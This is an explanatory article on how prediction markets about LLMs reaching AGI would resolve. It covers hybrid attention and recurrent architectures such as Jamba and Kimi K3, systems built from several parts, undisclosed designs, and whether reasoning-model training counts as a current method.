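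The imbalance pushes the price up. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 60% chance that LLMs are capable of AGI. If they are, the trader expects the market to resolve yes 90% of the time. If they aren't, the trader expects it to resolve no only 25% of the time. Otherwise, the market resolves N/A and traders get a refund. The chance of a yes is then 54% and the chance of a no is 10%, so a yes share is worth 0.54 / 0.64, or about 0.84 mana. The trader should be willing to buy at any price below 84%, despite believing that the true probability is 60%. The 74% price in June 2025 could therefore come from traders who think the probability is well below 74%.

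In the description, King warns of two more biases. Traders who expect AI to cause a catastrophe should pay less for yes shares, because they think they are more likely to die in futures where LLMs can reach AGI, and so would have less use for mana in them. Traders who don't expect a catastrophe should pay more, because they would rather have their winnings early and a yes would probably come sooner than a no.

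## What if the first AGI is a hybrid, or its design is secret?

Manifold's transformer market counts linear attention as attention but excludes recurrence and state-space layers such as Mamba. Many layers belong to both groups, because linear attention is a form of recurrence and some state-space layers are a form of linear attention, so the rule gives conflicting answers about them. The overlap matters because some language models no longer use ordinary attention alone. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then by far the largest model with publicly downloadable weights, and about three-quarters of its mixing layers belong to both groups.

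### The same layer as attention and as recurrence

In ordinary self-attention, or softmax attention, the network compares the current token's query *q*ₜ with each token's key *k*ᵢ to set the weight of that token's value *v*ᵢ. The output is

*o*ₜ = Σ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) *v*ᵢ ÷ Σ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

where both sums run over all the tokens up to *t*, and *d* is the length of a key. The exponential makes every weight positive and favors close matches, and the division makes the weights add up to one. But the exponential applies to each pairing of a query with a key, so the network can't add up the earlier tokens before it knows the query. It has to store every key and value, and that store grows with the text.

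Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with the simpler comparison of linear attention. (An RNN is a recurrent neural network.) Apart from some scaling, the running state *S* and the output are then:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

*o*ₜ = *S*ₜᵀ*q*ₜ

This is attention because the output is still a sum of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. It is also recurrence because each state depends only on the previous state and the current token. Katharopoulos and colleagues could train the network on a whole sequence at once, like a transformer, and run it one step at a time, like a recurrent network. Running it this way made it up to 4,000 times faster at generating very long sequences.

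Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, started from state-space models (SSMs) and arrived at almost the same layer. In the notation above, their Mamba-2 layer has the update

*S*ₜ = *a*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

where *a*ₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current token, so that old information fades. If *a*ₜ is always 1, nothing fades and the layer is plain linear attention. Dao and Gu showed that there is a second way to calculate the output, which looks much more like attention. The network compares the query with every earlier key, and then shrinks each result by all the fading that has happened since that token.

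A small example with three tokens shows that the two calculations give the same result. Each key has two numbers and each value is a single number, so the state is a pair of numbers. In the last column, the state halves before each new token.

| Token | Key | Value | State without fading | State with fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 4 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 2) |
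| 3 | (1, 1) | 6 | (10, 8) | (7, 7) |

Let the third token's query be (2, 1). Its matches with the three keys are 2, 1 and 3, so attention without fading gives 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 28. The recurrent calculation uses only the final state and gives the same result, 2 × 10 + 1 × 8 = 28. Fading multiplies the first match by a quarter and the second by a half, so both become 0.5. Attention then gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 21, and the final state gives 2 × 7 + 1 × 7 = 21.

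Suppose the first AGI mixes information between tokens only with layers like the one in the last column. Manifold's criteria list Mamba as an example of the state-space operations that don't count, so the answer appears to be no. But *Kimi Linear*, a 2025 paper from Moonshot, calls Mamba-2 "a typical linear attention", and *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) includes the newer Mamba-3 in a list of "recurrent linear attention architectures". If the judge follows this usage, attention does all of the mixing and the answer is yes. A judge who finds the case ambiguous has to go by the developers' own description, so two networks that do identical arithmetic could get different answers if their developers describe them differently.

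The equivalence has limits. Mamba-2 is a simplified version of the original Mamba, and Dao and Gu warn in a footnote that the connection holds only for "certain flavors of attention". Softmax attention is excluded because an exact running state for it would have to be infinitely large. So ordinary attention, whose memory grows with the text, does differ from layers with a fixed-size state. The market's creator drew the line elsewhere, between some fixed-size layers and others.

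### Three real hybrids

Even a little attention can recover details that a fixed-size state loses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, trained a small recurrent network on a task that required exact recall, and it got 99.4% of the answers wrong. When they added a single attention layer, the errors disappeared. The comparison was unequal because the attention layer also gave the network far more memory, but it shows how much one layer can contribute.

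Chen and colleagues conjecture that the cost of running models will push the whole field towards hybrids. They argue that a fixed-size state can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and that a network with only attention and a fixed number of layers can't carry out an unlimited chain of dependent steps. The second claim relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory, and it doesn't apply to models that write out their reasoning, as the leading models do. Still, anyone who finds the conjecture plausible should give a hybrid a good chance of being the first AGI.

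Jamba, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, was an early large hybrid. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with four blocks, each made of one attention layer and seven Mamba layers. On a text of 256,000 tokens, the model's store of keys and values takes up 4 gigabytes, compared with 32 for Mixtral, a transformer with a similar number of active weights. Even with only four attention layers, Jamba could find a single statement hidden in a text of that length.

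Moonshot's hybrids replace Mamba with a layer called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Kimi Linear*. KDA has a fixed-size state and corrects it instead of just adding to it. If the state holds the value 4 for some key and the new value is 6, plain linear attention adds them and ends up with 10. KDA looks up the 4 and adds only the difference, 2, so the state then holds 6. It also lets rows of the state fade at different speeds, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains in describing another model that uses KDA.

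Kimi Linear has 20 KDA layers and 7 full-attention layers, according to Chen and colleagues. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. The full-attention layers in both models use multi-head latent attention, a version of softmax attention that stores keys and values in compressed form. In the next version, K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot kept the 69 KDA layers but changed the 24 full-attention layers. Those layers now use sparse attention, and each query reads at most 2,048 selected positions, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

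### How three markets would classify them

The transformer market requires attention to account for more than half of the mixing, measured by number of weights. Jamba falls well short because it has seven times as many Mamba layers as attention layers, and a standard Mamba layer has more weights than an attention layer of the same width.

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* gives enough configuration values for a rough count of the model's mixing weights. The network represents each token by 7,168 numbers, and its 96 attention heads handle 128 numbers each, for a total of 12,288. A matrix that converts between these two sizes has about 88 million weights. A KDA layer needs roughly five such matrices, for its queries, keys, values, gate and output, or about 440 million weights. A full-attention layer has only about 230 million because it uses much smaller matrices to produce its queries,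 keys and values. Across the whole network, full attention has about 5.6 billion of the 36 billion mixing weights, or 15%.

Attention does 100% of K3's mixing if KDA counts as linear attention, and 15% if it counts as recurrence. For any threshold between those figures, the result depends on how KDA is classified. The technical literature doesn't settle which label is right. In one sentence of their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call KDA a "linear attention module" and refer to its "finite-state RNN memory".

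Designers are unlikely to raise the share of full-attention layers close to a half, because they have little reason to. In *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot compared several ratios of KDA layers to full-attention layers by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity on new text was 5.65 at three to one, 5.66 at one to one, 5.82 at fifteen to one, and 5.77 with full attention alone. The one-to-one mix did almost as well as three to one but needed more computing resources to run. The Alice AI model also uses three to one, and other designs use five or seven to one.

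If the market counted calculations instead of weights, it could resolve the opposite way. When K3 produces a token at the end of a million-token text, each full-attention layer compares the query with about a million keys and adds up a million values. That takes at least 26 billion multiplications, compared with less than half a billion in a KDA layer. Full attention then does about 95% of the mixing arithmetic with 15% of the weights.

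The two types of layer also may not do separate jobs whose shares a judge could compare. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examined how hybrid language models look up information from earlier in a text. The softmax layers did the lookup, but the linear layers helped build the query, which determines what the softmax layers look for. The market's basic definition refers to the network's "primary mechanism" for combining information across positions, but a lookup in these networks depends on both mechanisms.

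Barnett's market on robotic AGI sets no minimum share for attention, so all three hybrids seem to use enough of it to qualify. (They are not robots, but the architecture criteria would be the same.) The obstacle is that the market also requires positional encoding. Jamba's designers found that they could leave it out because the Mamba layers already process the tokens in order. Kimi Linear and K3 have no separate positional encoding either, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier model that omitted it entirely.

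Read literally, Manifold's criteria would therefore disqualify all three. A good counterargument is that Barnett also permits "variations in the positional encoding methods", and *Kimi Linear* describes KDA as a kind of learnable position embedding. If Barnett accepts this, the recurrent part of the network counts as its positional encoding, which is one of the parts that make it a transformer.

Barnett's generous list matches how people saw these designs in 2023. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, compiled a bibliography of ways to make attention more efficient, which listed recurrence, compressed states and state-space models among the fixes for transformers. Gwern wrote in mid-2023 that none of the variants had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. A hybrid could still seem like a transformer with a minor fix, even if most of its layers were new.

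A third market, Manifold's *Will Transformer-Based LLMs Make Up ≥75% of Parameters*, covers the most capable publicly known general AI at the end of 2029, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. It resolves yes if LLMs contain at least 75% of the system's neural-network weights. A model counts as an LLM if it is trained mainly to predict the next token and its architecture is "based primarily on transformers".

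The 75% threshold is much less useful for hybrids than it looks, because it applies to whole models, not layers. Almost all of K3's 2.8 trillion weights belong to a single language model, and the separate network that processes images has only 401 million. LLMs therefore make up either more than 99.9% of the system or none of it, depending on whether K3 is based primarily on transformers. Counting layer by layer would be no better, because most of K3's weights are in its "experts", alternative feed-forward networks that process each token separately, and all the mixing layers together hold only about 1.3%.

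The creator gives one hint about how to classify hybrids. A Mamba or RWKV model trained to imitate an LLM doesn't count as an LLM, because its architecture is not a transformer. Jamba consists mostly of Mamba layers, so it probably wouldn't count either. KDA is not on the list, and the definition allows for "similar variants" of transformers, so the Moonshot models might or might not count.

| | Jamba | Kimi Linear | Kimi K3 |
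|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention layers | 4 of 32 | 7 of 27 | 24 of 93 |
| Other mixing layers | 28 Mamba | 20 KDA | 69 KDA |
| Attention does most of the mixing | No | Only if KDA counts as attention | Only if KDA counts as attention |
| Barnett's permitted changes | Yes, if Mamba can replace positional encoding | Yes, if KDA can replace it | Yes, if KDA can replace it |
| LLMs hold 75% of the weights | Probably not | Depends on "based primarily on transformers" | Depends on "based primarily on transformers" |

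The three markets differ most on Jamba's design. A first AGI with that design could count as transformer-like in Barnett's market but not as a transformer in the other two, even though its full design would be public.

### Systems made of several parts

Many of the most capable AI systems combine several parts, which may include an LLM, a web browser, a database, a program that runs code and several copies of the model working at once. A market's rules have to specify which of these parts to judge.

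For an LLM that looks things up, both markets with rules on this point exclude the retrieval system. The transformer market counts only the core model, and the 75% market excludes databases because they contain no trained weights. These rules are easy to apply when the core model is an ordinary transformer. But Chen and colleagues point out that an external store can do the same job as attention. A purely recurrent model that saves every document and searches them when needed has exact recall, even though its own state has a fixed size. They offer this as an extension of their hypothesis and did not test it. If the first AGI worked this way, the transformer market would resolve no, because the part that resembles attention would be outside the network.

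The markets resolve differently more often when a system includes several neural networks. The 75% market depends on the share of weights, while the transformer market depends on which model does most of the reasoning and planning. For example, a robot might have a planning network with 20 billion weights, and no attention, that gives instructions to a transformer LLM with 300 billion. The LLM would have 94% of the weights, so the 75% market would resolve yes. The transformer market would resolve no if its creator decided that the small planner does most of the reasoning and planning.

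Teams of agents add another complication. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) documents a team called Agent Swarm, and Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product brand, describes in its K3 launch post an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events that used more than 20 subagents at once. If all the agents are copies of one model, the team has that model's architecture. If different models share the reasoning equally, none of them is responsible for the majority of it, and the transformer market has no rule for that case.

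Under the 75% market's rules, the judge combines the weights of all the LLM agents, but the rules don't specify whether to count copies. A system with one 300-billion-weight LLM and a 150-billion-weight network for controlling a robot is 67% LLM, which is below the threshold. If the system runs three copies of the LLM and each one counts, the LLMs have 900 billion of 1,050 billion weights, or 86%. The owner could then change the result from no to yes by running more copies of the same model.

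Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combines a neural network with Lean, a formal prover that checks each step of a mathematical proof by fixed rules. The network suggests steps, Lean rejects invalid ones, and a search procedure selects which line of argument to pursue. Under the 75% market's rules, only the network would count, because Lean and the search procedure have no trained weights. If the network were an LLM, the system would count as 100% LLM, even if it could prove very little without the search.

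That result is defensible for a question about weights, but we learn little from it about where the system's ability comes from. In the transformer market, the creator would have to decide whether searching and checking are part of "reasoning". Even if they are, the rule is based on the model responsible for most of the reasoning, and a hand-written search program isn't a neural network with an architecture to classify. The creator could call the system a non-transformer or judge only the network.

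### When the developers keep the design secret

All the verdicts so far assume that the judge can see the design. Anyone can see Kimi K3's, because Moonshot has published the weights, a technical report and the number of each type of layer. When the company launched the model on 16 July 2026, it described KDA and the full-attention layers but gave no layer counts. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from that time, lists the number of active weights, the training data and the training methods among the things Moonshot had not disclosed. Moonshot released the weights and the report on 27 July. A judge who had to resolve a market in the eleven days between would have known which types of layer the model used but not their proportions.

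Other developers of open-weight models are similarly open about their designs. In 2026 Raschka published architecture notes on models from several of them, including one from Thinking Machines Lab with 975 billion weights. But the most open developers don't necessarily have the most capable models. In its launch post, Kimi acknowledged that K3 trailed two proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

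Companies that keep their weights private have often disclosed little about a model's architecture beyond a label. In its 2023 report, OpenAI called GPT-4 a "Transformer-style" model and withheld its size and other architectural details. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro described a transformer-based mixture of experts without giving layer counts. Such labels would be enough to resolve the transformer market, which falls back on the developers' description, but they would not show how much attention contributes to mixing information between tokens. A company could truthfully call a network like K3 "transformer-based" because it contains softmax attention.

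The labels for hybrids are less helpful still. AI21 Labs calls Jamba a "hybrid Transformer-Mamba" model, while Nvidia calls its Nemotron-H family "hybrid Mamba-Transformer" models. The market's default depends on whether developers present a model as a transformer or as an alternative to one, and these names fit both or neither. Moonshot's model card avoids the word "transformer" and announces a "New Architecture" built on two components with "attention" in their names. (The second, Attention Residuals, lets a layer draw on earlier layers, not on other tokens, so it shouldn't count towards the mixing.)

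Barnett's market defaults to no if the evidence is missing, but people have until 2100 to produce it. If a robot meets the AGI test in 2035, the company could publish the design, employees could describe it or the weights could leak at any time in the next 65 years. Companies rarely have a commercial reason to protect a design that is decades out of date.

The 75% market has a much shorter window, since it concerns the leading system on 31 December 2029. It resolves no if nobody can establish that system's parameter count. The creator wrote this rule under the heading of leaked systems, but added that the burden of proof is on yes. A trader might be 90% sure that the top system will be almost entirely an LLM, but only 20% sure that anyone outside the company will know its size. If the two are independent, the chance of a yes is 18%. Someone who saw only a price of 18% could easily conclude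 that traders expected LLMs to lose their lead.

The same market also has a clause that could exclude secret systems. To be "publicly-known", a system must be "openly released or credibly leaked with reproducible technical details", such as a parameter count, an architecture and benchmark results. If benchmark results alone are enough, a closed commercial model qualifies, but the market then probably resolves no because the model's size is unknown. If the judge requires more, the market is about the best model with a published design. In July 2026 that could have been K3, whose parameter count is public, and the only difficulty would be deciding whether it is based primarily on transformers.

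Some judges may have to rely on what insiders say. Manifold has a market on whether transformers are the last technology needed before AGI, and its draft criteria refer to statements from leading researchers as well as published work. Researchers can describe a design in general terms without giving away anything a competitor could copy. They also disagree. The market's description quotes Jerry Tworek, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, as saying that transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last technology. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects that one or two more breakthroughs are needed, but considers large foundation models a key component of the final system. Both were predicting what AGI would need. Once it exists, people who have seen the design could say what it contains, though they might still disagree about whether to call it a transformer.

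Outsiders could also look for clues in how a secret model behaves. Full attention takes longer per token as the text grows, while KDA takes the same time for each token, so a model that stays fast on very long texts might rely mostly on a fixed-size state. This would be weak evidence, because sparse attention also saves much time on long texts and a company can hide a slowdown by using more chips. Even a perfect measurement of speed would not show how many weights are in each type of layer, which is the number needed to resolve the transformer market.

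## What counts as "current methods" when methods keep changing?

Developers can change how they train a network without changing its layers, so even a complete diagram of the first AGI might not show whether existing methods were enough or a new one was needed. Several forecasting questions depend on that distinction, and their writers have had to decide how much a method can change before it counts as new. Some questions use the size of the missing insight as the test, and some rely on a word such as "current". Others list the permitted techniques from particular years or offer a scale with several grades.

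Reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering, are a good test of these rules. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic followed within months. The network can be an ordinary transformer, so a reasoning model counts the same as any other LLM in a question about architecture. In a question about current methods, its status depends on whether the new training is considered a tweak or a new paradigm.

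### What the new training does

In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025), Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, explains the purpose of reasoning. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers, but they need to write down the steps. Early LLMs had no scratch pad for this. They also couldn't learn to use one by imitating people, because most published text gives conclusions without the thinking that led to them, so the model had to learn for itself which chains of thought work.

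The usual way to teach this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers choose problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives a reward of 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to each wrong one. A popular version called GRPO then compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

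advantage = (*r* − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two attempts out of eight are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over many problems, the model learns habits such as checking its work and starting again when an approach fails.

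If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward, so the formula gives none of them an advantage and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore needs a pre-trained LLM that already succeeds some of the time, which makes it look like an extra stage of an existing method. But the model can also learn ways of working that were never written out in full in its training data, which makes RLVR look like something new.

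The effect on performance was large. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to another grid. When the test launched in March 2025, LLMs without reasoning scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in the single digits (ARC Prize, 2025). By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

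In its end-of-year review, ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems a technology "on par with the invention of LLMs" and compared their importance to that of the transformer. This is about as strong a case as anyone has made for a new paradigm, but under most of the forecasting questions, the training behind these systems counts as a tweak.

### Insights as big as deep learning

In November 2020, a few months after GPT-3, *AGI Predictions* (2020) polled readers of the forum LessWrong on how many big ideas were still missing for AGI. Readers gave one probability that deep learning would lead to AGI with only "small variations" and no further insights as big as deep learning itself, another that it would take one to three more insights of that size, and a third that it would take more than three. Only one of these outcomes can happen, so a reader's three probabilities could add up to no more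 than 100%.

The comments give only a rough idea of how people voted. One reader, who thought deep learning was a very big deal, was surprised that so many others seemed to expect further insights as important. The reader's charitable explanation was that the others didn't think deep learning was a big deal. The votes are also weak evidence of expert opinion, because any LessWrong user could vote and could see how others had voted before choosing. Another reader worried that seeing those votes would heavily influence people.

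A commenter who wanted to know what voters had in mind drew up a list of advances by size:

| Size of the advance | Examples |
|---|---|
| As big as deep learning, already made | Reinforcement learning methods such as Q-learning; the artificial neuron (a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function) |
| As big as deep learning, still to come | A successor to backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change; a successor to Q-learning and its relatives; an alternative to the artificial neuron; full brain simulation |
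| Hard to classify | Breakthroughs in the automated search for network designs, or in networks that learn to use an external memory |
| Smaller | Networks that learn from several senses at once without labels; networks that choose what to learn from; a defense against inputs designed to fool a network |

The commenter then asked whether people who expected more than three insights thought the "smaller" advances would not be enough, thought the bigger ones were necessary, or disagreed about where the dividing lines were. The replies didn't settle the question. Two voters could have expected the same discoveries and chosen different answers if one counted a better way of learning from video as a big insight and the other didn't.

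The transformer isn't on the list and would probably count as a smaller advance, since developers still train it by backpropagation and build much of it from ordinary artificial neurons. By this standard, an equally original replacement for the transformer could still count as a small variation on deep learning.

Reasoning models also count as a small variation under the poll's own example, "something like GPT-N + RL + scaling", where "RL" means reinforcement learning. That example fairly describes o1, which OpenAI released nearly four years later. The commenter's list supports the same conclusion, because it treats reinforcement learning as an insight that researchers already had. GRPO adjusts the model's behavior directly, using a decades-old approach, and isn't a successor to Q-learning. The best counterargument comes from the row of hard cases. A chain of thought works much like an external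 memory, since the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back later, so a strict judge might not call it a minor change.

McGrew's view is harder to fit into the poll. He thinks that people looking back from 2035 will see three fundamental ideas behind increasingly intelligent machines: language models built on transformers, scaled-up pre-training and reasoning. He expects important refinements after that, but no new fundamental ideas. By November 2020 researchers had the first two of these three ideas. OpenAI was experimenting with letting models compute for longer, but McGrew dates its serious work on reasoning to 2021. Someone who fully agreed with him could therefore have answered either "small variations" or one more insight, depending on whether they considered an idea as important as the transformer to be as important as deep learning.

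### When is a "current" LLM current?

Manifold's market on whether tweaking current LLMs will lead to AGI has a rule that looks simpler. A yes requires an AI "based on the current LLM framework" that can do diverse tasks without specific training for each, reason about as well as an average adult, and pass a recognized AGI benchmark, such as a general Turing test. The market resolves no if passing such a benchmark requires a technology outside that framework, or if a breakthrough clearly separate from the path of current LLMs leads to AGI. It can also resolve no before AGI exists if the AI community agrees that refining existing models won't be enough.

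One trader asked about a new architecture that was still pre-trained on a great deal of text, along with other kinds of data, but had explicit representations of its goals, plans and short-term memories. The creator answered that a system counts if its core is still an LLM. Developers may add a memory, separate models for images and audio, programs that evaluate the LLM's output, and software that splits a request into parts and runs the LLM on each, but the LLM has to make the decisions and solve the problems. If Google reached AGI with a model like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, the answer would be no, even if an LLM turned its conclusions into text.

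By this rule, reinforcement learning for reasoning is a tweak, because it changes the LLM's weights and the LLM still does the problem-solving. AlphaGo also learned by reinforcement, from winning and losing games, but the creator objected to it because its core is not an LLM. That objection doesn't apply to reasoning models, which have an LLM at their core. A trader who wanted the question to resolve no would have to rely on the breakthrough clause and argue, as ARC Prize does, that reasoning systems are as big an invention as LLMs were.

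The creator never gave a date for "current". The exchange about the core was at least a year old when the page was archived in April 2025, so the market opened before o1-preview. If "current" means the LLMs of that time, enough changes will eventually add up to more than a tweak. If it means the LLMs in use when someone judges the question, the standard will change as LLMs do. Reasoning was new in 2024 and ordinary by 2026. Kimi K3's mix of attention and recurrent layers could be ordinary by 2028, and so could models that keep learning while people use them. Each is a modest change to the previous generation of LLMs, so a judge who always compares a system with the one before it might only ever find tweaks.

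Reasoning models pass under either meaning, so they can't be used to tell which one the creator intended. The market closes in 2030, but the creator promises to extend it as needed, so the meaning of "current" has more time to change. The price was 18% in the April 2025 copy, when 26 people had traded. That is low for such a lenient rule, although some traders may have expected a consensus against LLMs to form before any AGI arrived.

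### A recipe from 2023 to 2025

A list of techniques with dates avoids that drift. Manifold's *Will scaling transformers lead to a 60% score on ARC-AGI-2?* requires a "plain transformer model" to score at least 60% by 2030, with no limit on cost. The model has to follow the recipe common between 2023 and 2025. The creator's list includes training on human or AI feedback, chains of thought, document retrieval and vision encoders, which convert images into a form the model can use. Any specialized component must also consist of "vanilla transformer blocks". New built-in assumptions about how to solve problems, such as tree search or hand-written logic, don't qualify.

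RLVR wasn't on the original list, so a trader asked about it. In October 2025 the creator ruled that RLVR, GRPO and PPO (an older reinforcement learning method) were all allowed. Training on data generated by other models was also allowed, as long as the final model followed the recipe. The ruling fits the dates, since several companies were using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models by early 2025. It also mattered a great deal to the outcome, because excluding the new training would have made the market a bet on LLMs without reasoning, which had scored 0% on the test in March 2025.

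The word "scaling" in the title is therefore misleading. According to ARC Prize (2024), the dominant public view from 2022 until mid-2024 was that LLMs would reach AGI with ever more training data and parameters. Someone who held that view might see the success of RLVR as evidence that scaling wasn't enough, but in this market it counts towards a yes.

AI systems have now passed 60%. In mid-February 2026, the creator of another market, Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, noted that a version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%. A week later, the plain-transformer market stood at 98% but hadn't resolved. Between June and November 2026, ARC Prize listed more than two dozen other results above 60%, from companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. The remaining doubt is whether any of these models is a plain enough transformer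 to count.

Kimi K3 scored 60.4%, just over the threshold, but it probably isn't a vanilla transformer because most of its mixing layers are not ordinary attention. Many other large models replace each feed-forward network with a set of alternative "experts". A purist might say that these aren't vanilla transformer blocks, but they were part of the common recipe in those years. The question's creator would have to decide whether the dates or the word "vanilla" takes priority.

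Search is a bigger problem. In 2025 a company called Poetiq built a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro. The loop, which is software that generates candidate solutions, checks them and tries again, raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. A reasoning model can do something similar without extra software, by writing in its chain of thought that a rule has failed and that it will try another. On one puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The market allows chains of thought but excludes tree search, so trial and error could be allowed when a model writes it out as text but excluded when separate code runs it. ARC Prize expects companies to move general refinement loops "behind the API", where customers see only the output. People outside the company then couldn't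 be sure which kind of system had produced the score.

The creator made the market easier to judge by asking about a benchmark instead of AGI, but this limits what a yes would mean. One trader objected that 60% on a single test isn't AGI "in any meaningful sense", since a system could do well on these puzzles and be useless at other tasks. ARC Prize also suspects that models have trained on similar puzzles, whether or not the companies intended it. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colors in its reasoning, even though ARC Prize's testing software doesn't mention ARC or explain which number represents which color.

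### A scale instead of a line

Manifold's market on whether transformers are the last technology needed before AGI has four answers: plain scaling, modified transformers, other kinds of foundation model, and a paradigm shift. A forecaster who expects a modified transformer can choose that answer without deciding whether the method is current or new.

Demis Hassabis's position shows why the middle grades are useful. He expects AGI to need one or two more breakthroughs, but told Big Technology that the only debate in his mind is whether large foundation models are "a key component or the only component". Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's. He would count as a skeptic on a yes-or-no question about current methods. On this scale he probably belongs in the second grade, which covers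 breakthroughs that build on transformers.

Jerry Tworek, whose doubts about transformers prompted the market, is harder to classify. He left OpenAI in January 2026, shortly before his interview on the Core Memory podcast, *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports that he sees room to improve the transformer but finds entirely new architectures more interesting. He originally thought scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI, but it turned out less powerful than he had hoped. He now thinks models also need multimodal perception and continual learning, which means learning from experience continuously instead of in a separate training phase. He still expects AGI by 2029.

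Tworek's interest in new architectures suggests one of the lower grades, but continual learning could be added to a transformer. The LessWrong poll would count continual learning by ordinary backpropagation as a small variation, but a new learning rule modeled on the brain as an insight on the level of deep learning. The creator of the market on tweaking LLMs would probably accept either, as long as the core was still an LLM. Neither technique is on the ARC-AGI-2 market's list of permitted methods.

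Reasoning models fit either of the top two grades. The market opened after Tworek's interview, when reasoning models were already standard, so "transformers scale the best" most naturally includes them. The draft criteria favor the second grade, because they require a no if "algorithmic breakthroughs" beyond transformers were essential to AGI, and reinforcement learning for reasoning is arguably such a breakthrough. But an AI wrote the draft, and the creator gives it little weight. The draft also has only yes-or-no rules, while the market has four answers, so it doesn't explain how to choose among the three that amount to a no.

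The lowest grade is closer to current methods than it sounds. Its example of a paradigm shift is JEPA, an approach that the researcher Yann LeCun favors. A JEPA network learns by predicting an abstract summary of a missing part of an image or video instead of the exact pixels. JEPA is deep learning, and the published versions use transformers. If it led to AGI, this market could resolve to "paradigm shift" while Barnett's Metaculus question about deep learning resolved yes.

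Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* assumes that reasoning was a new paradigm. Smarter models and larger context windows, which let a model read more text at once, don't count as the next one, but a "near-infinite context window" or a way for programmers to use autonomous agents would, so a big enough increase in an existing ability can be a paradigm. McGrew says the most interesting difference between o1-preview and the later o3 was that o3 could use tools while it reasoned, which OpenAI had known all along that it wanted. This is a step towards autonomous agents, which this market would treat as a possible new paradigm and McGrew as a refinement. Only three people had traded by July 2025, so the prices mean little.

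### Why three-quarters of researchers could doubt scaling

Forecasts for deep learning look very different from the most widely quoted survey result on current methods. In the November 2024 copy of Barnett's question, the median forecast for deep learning was 95%. Four months later, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report that included a survey of AI researchers, in which 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

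The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered questions on reasoning and 31% on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Those who chose to answer questions about AGI may also have had stronger opinions about it than their colleagues.

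The 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If those respondents each gave scaling a 20% chance and the other 24% each gave it 70%, the average would be 32%. Scaling is also only one way for deep learning to succeed, since new ideas can bring progress with very little scale. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, has only 7 million weights. It repeatedly revises its answer, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

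Suppose someone gives scaling a 20% chance of leading to AGI and some other route 80%. If *x* is the chance that the other route is also deep learning, the total for deep learning is 0.2 + 0.8*x*. For that total to reach 95%, *x* has to be about 94%. The mean forecast on Barnett's question was lower than the median, at 85%, which requires an *x* of only about 81%. Someone can consistently accept both the survey and the forecast only if they are confident that the missing ideas will be new kinds of deep learning.

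The meaning of "current" also matters here because AAAI's panel worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as reasoning models were appearing. Its chapter on reasoning mentions "so-called 'large reasoning models'" as a line of research, alongside attempts to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. A respondent who took scaling to mean bigger pre-training runs could have answered "unlikely" while expecting reasoning models to succeed.

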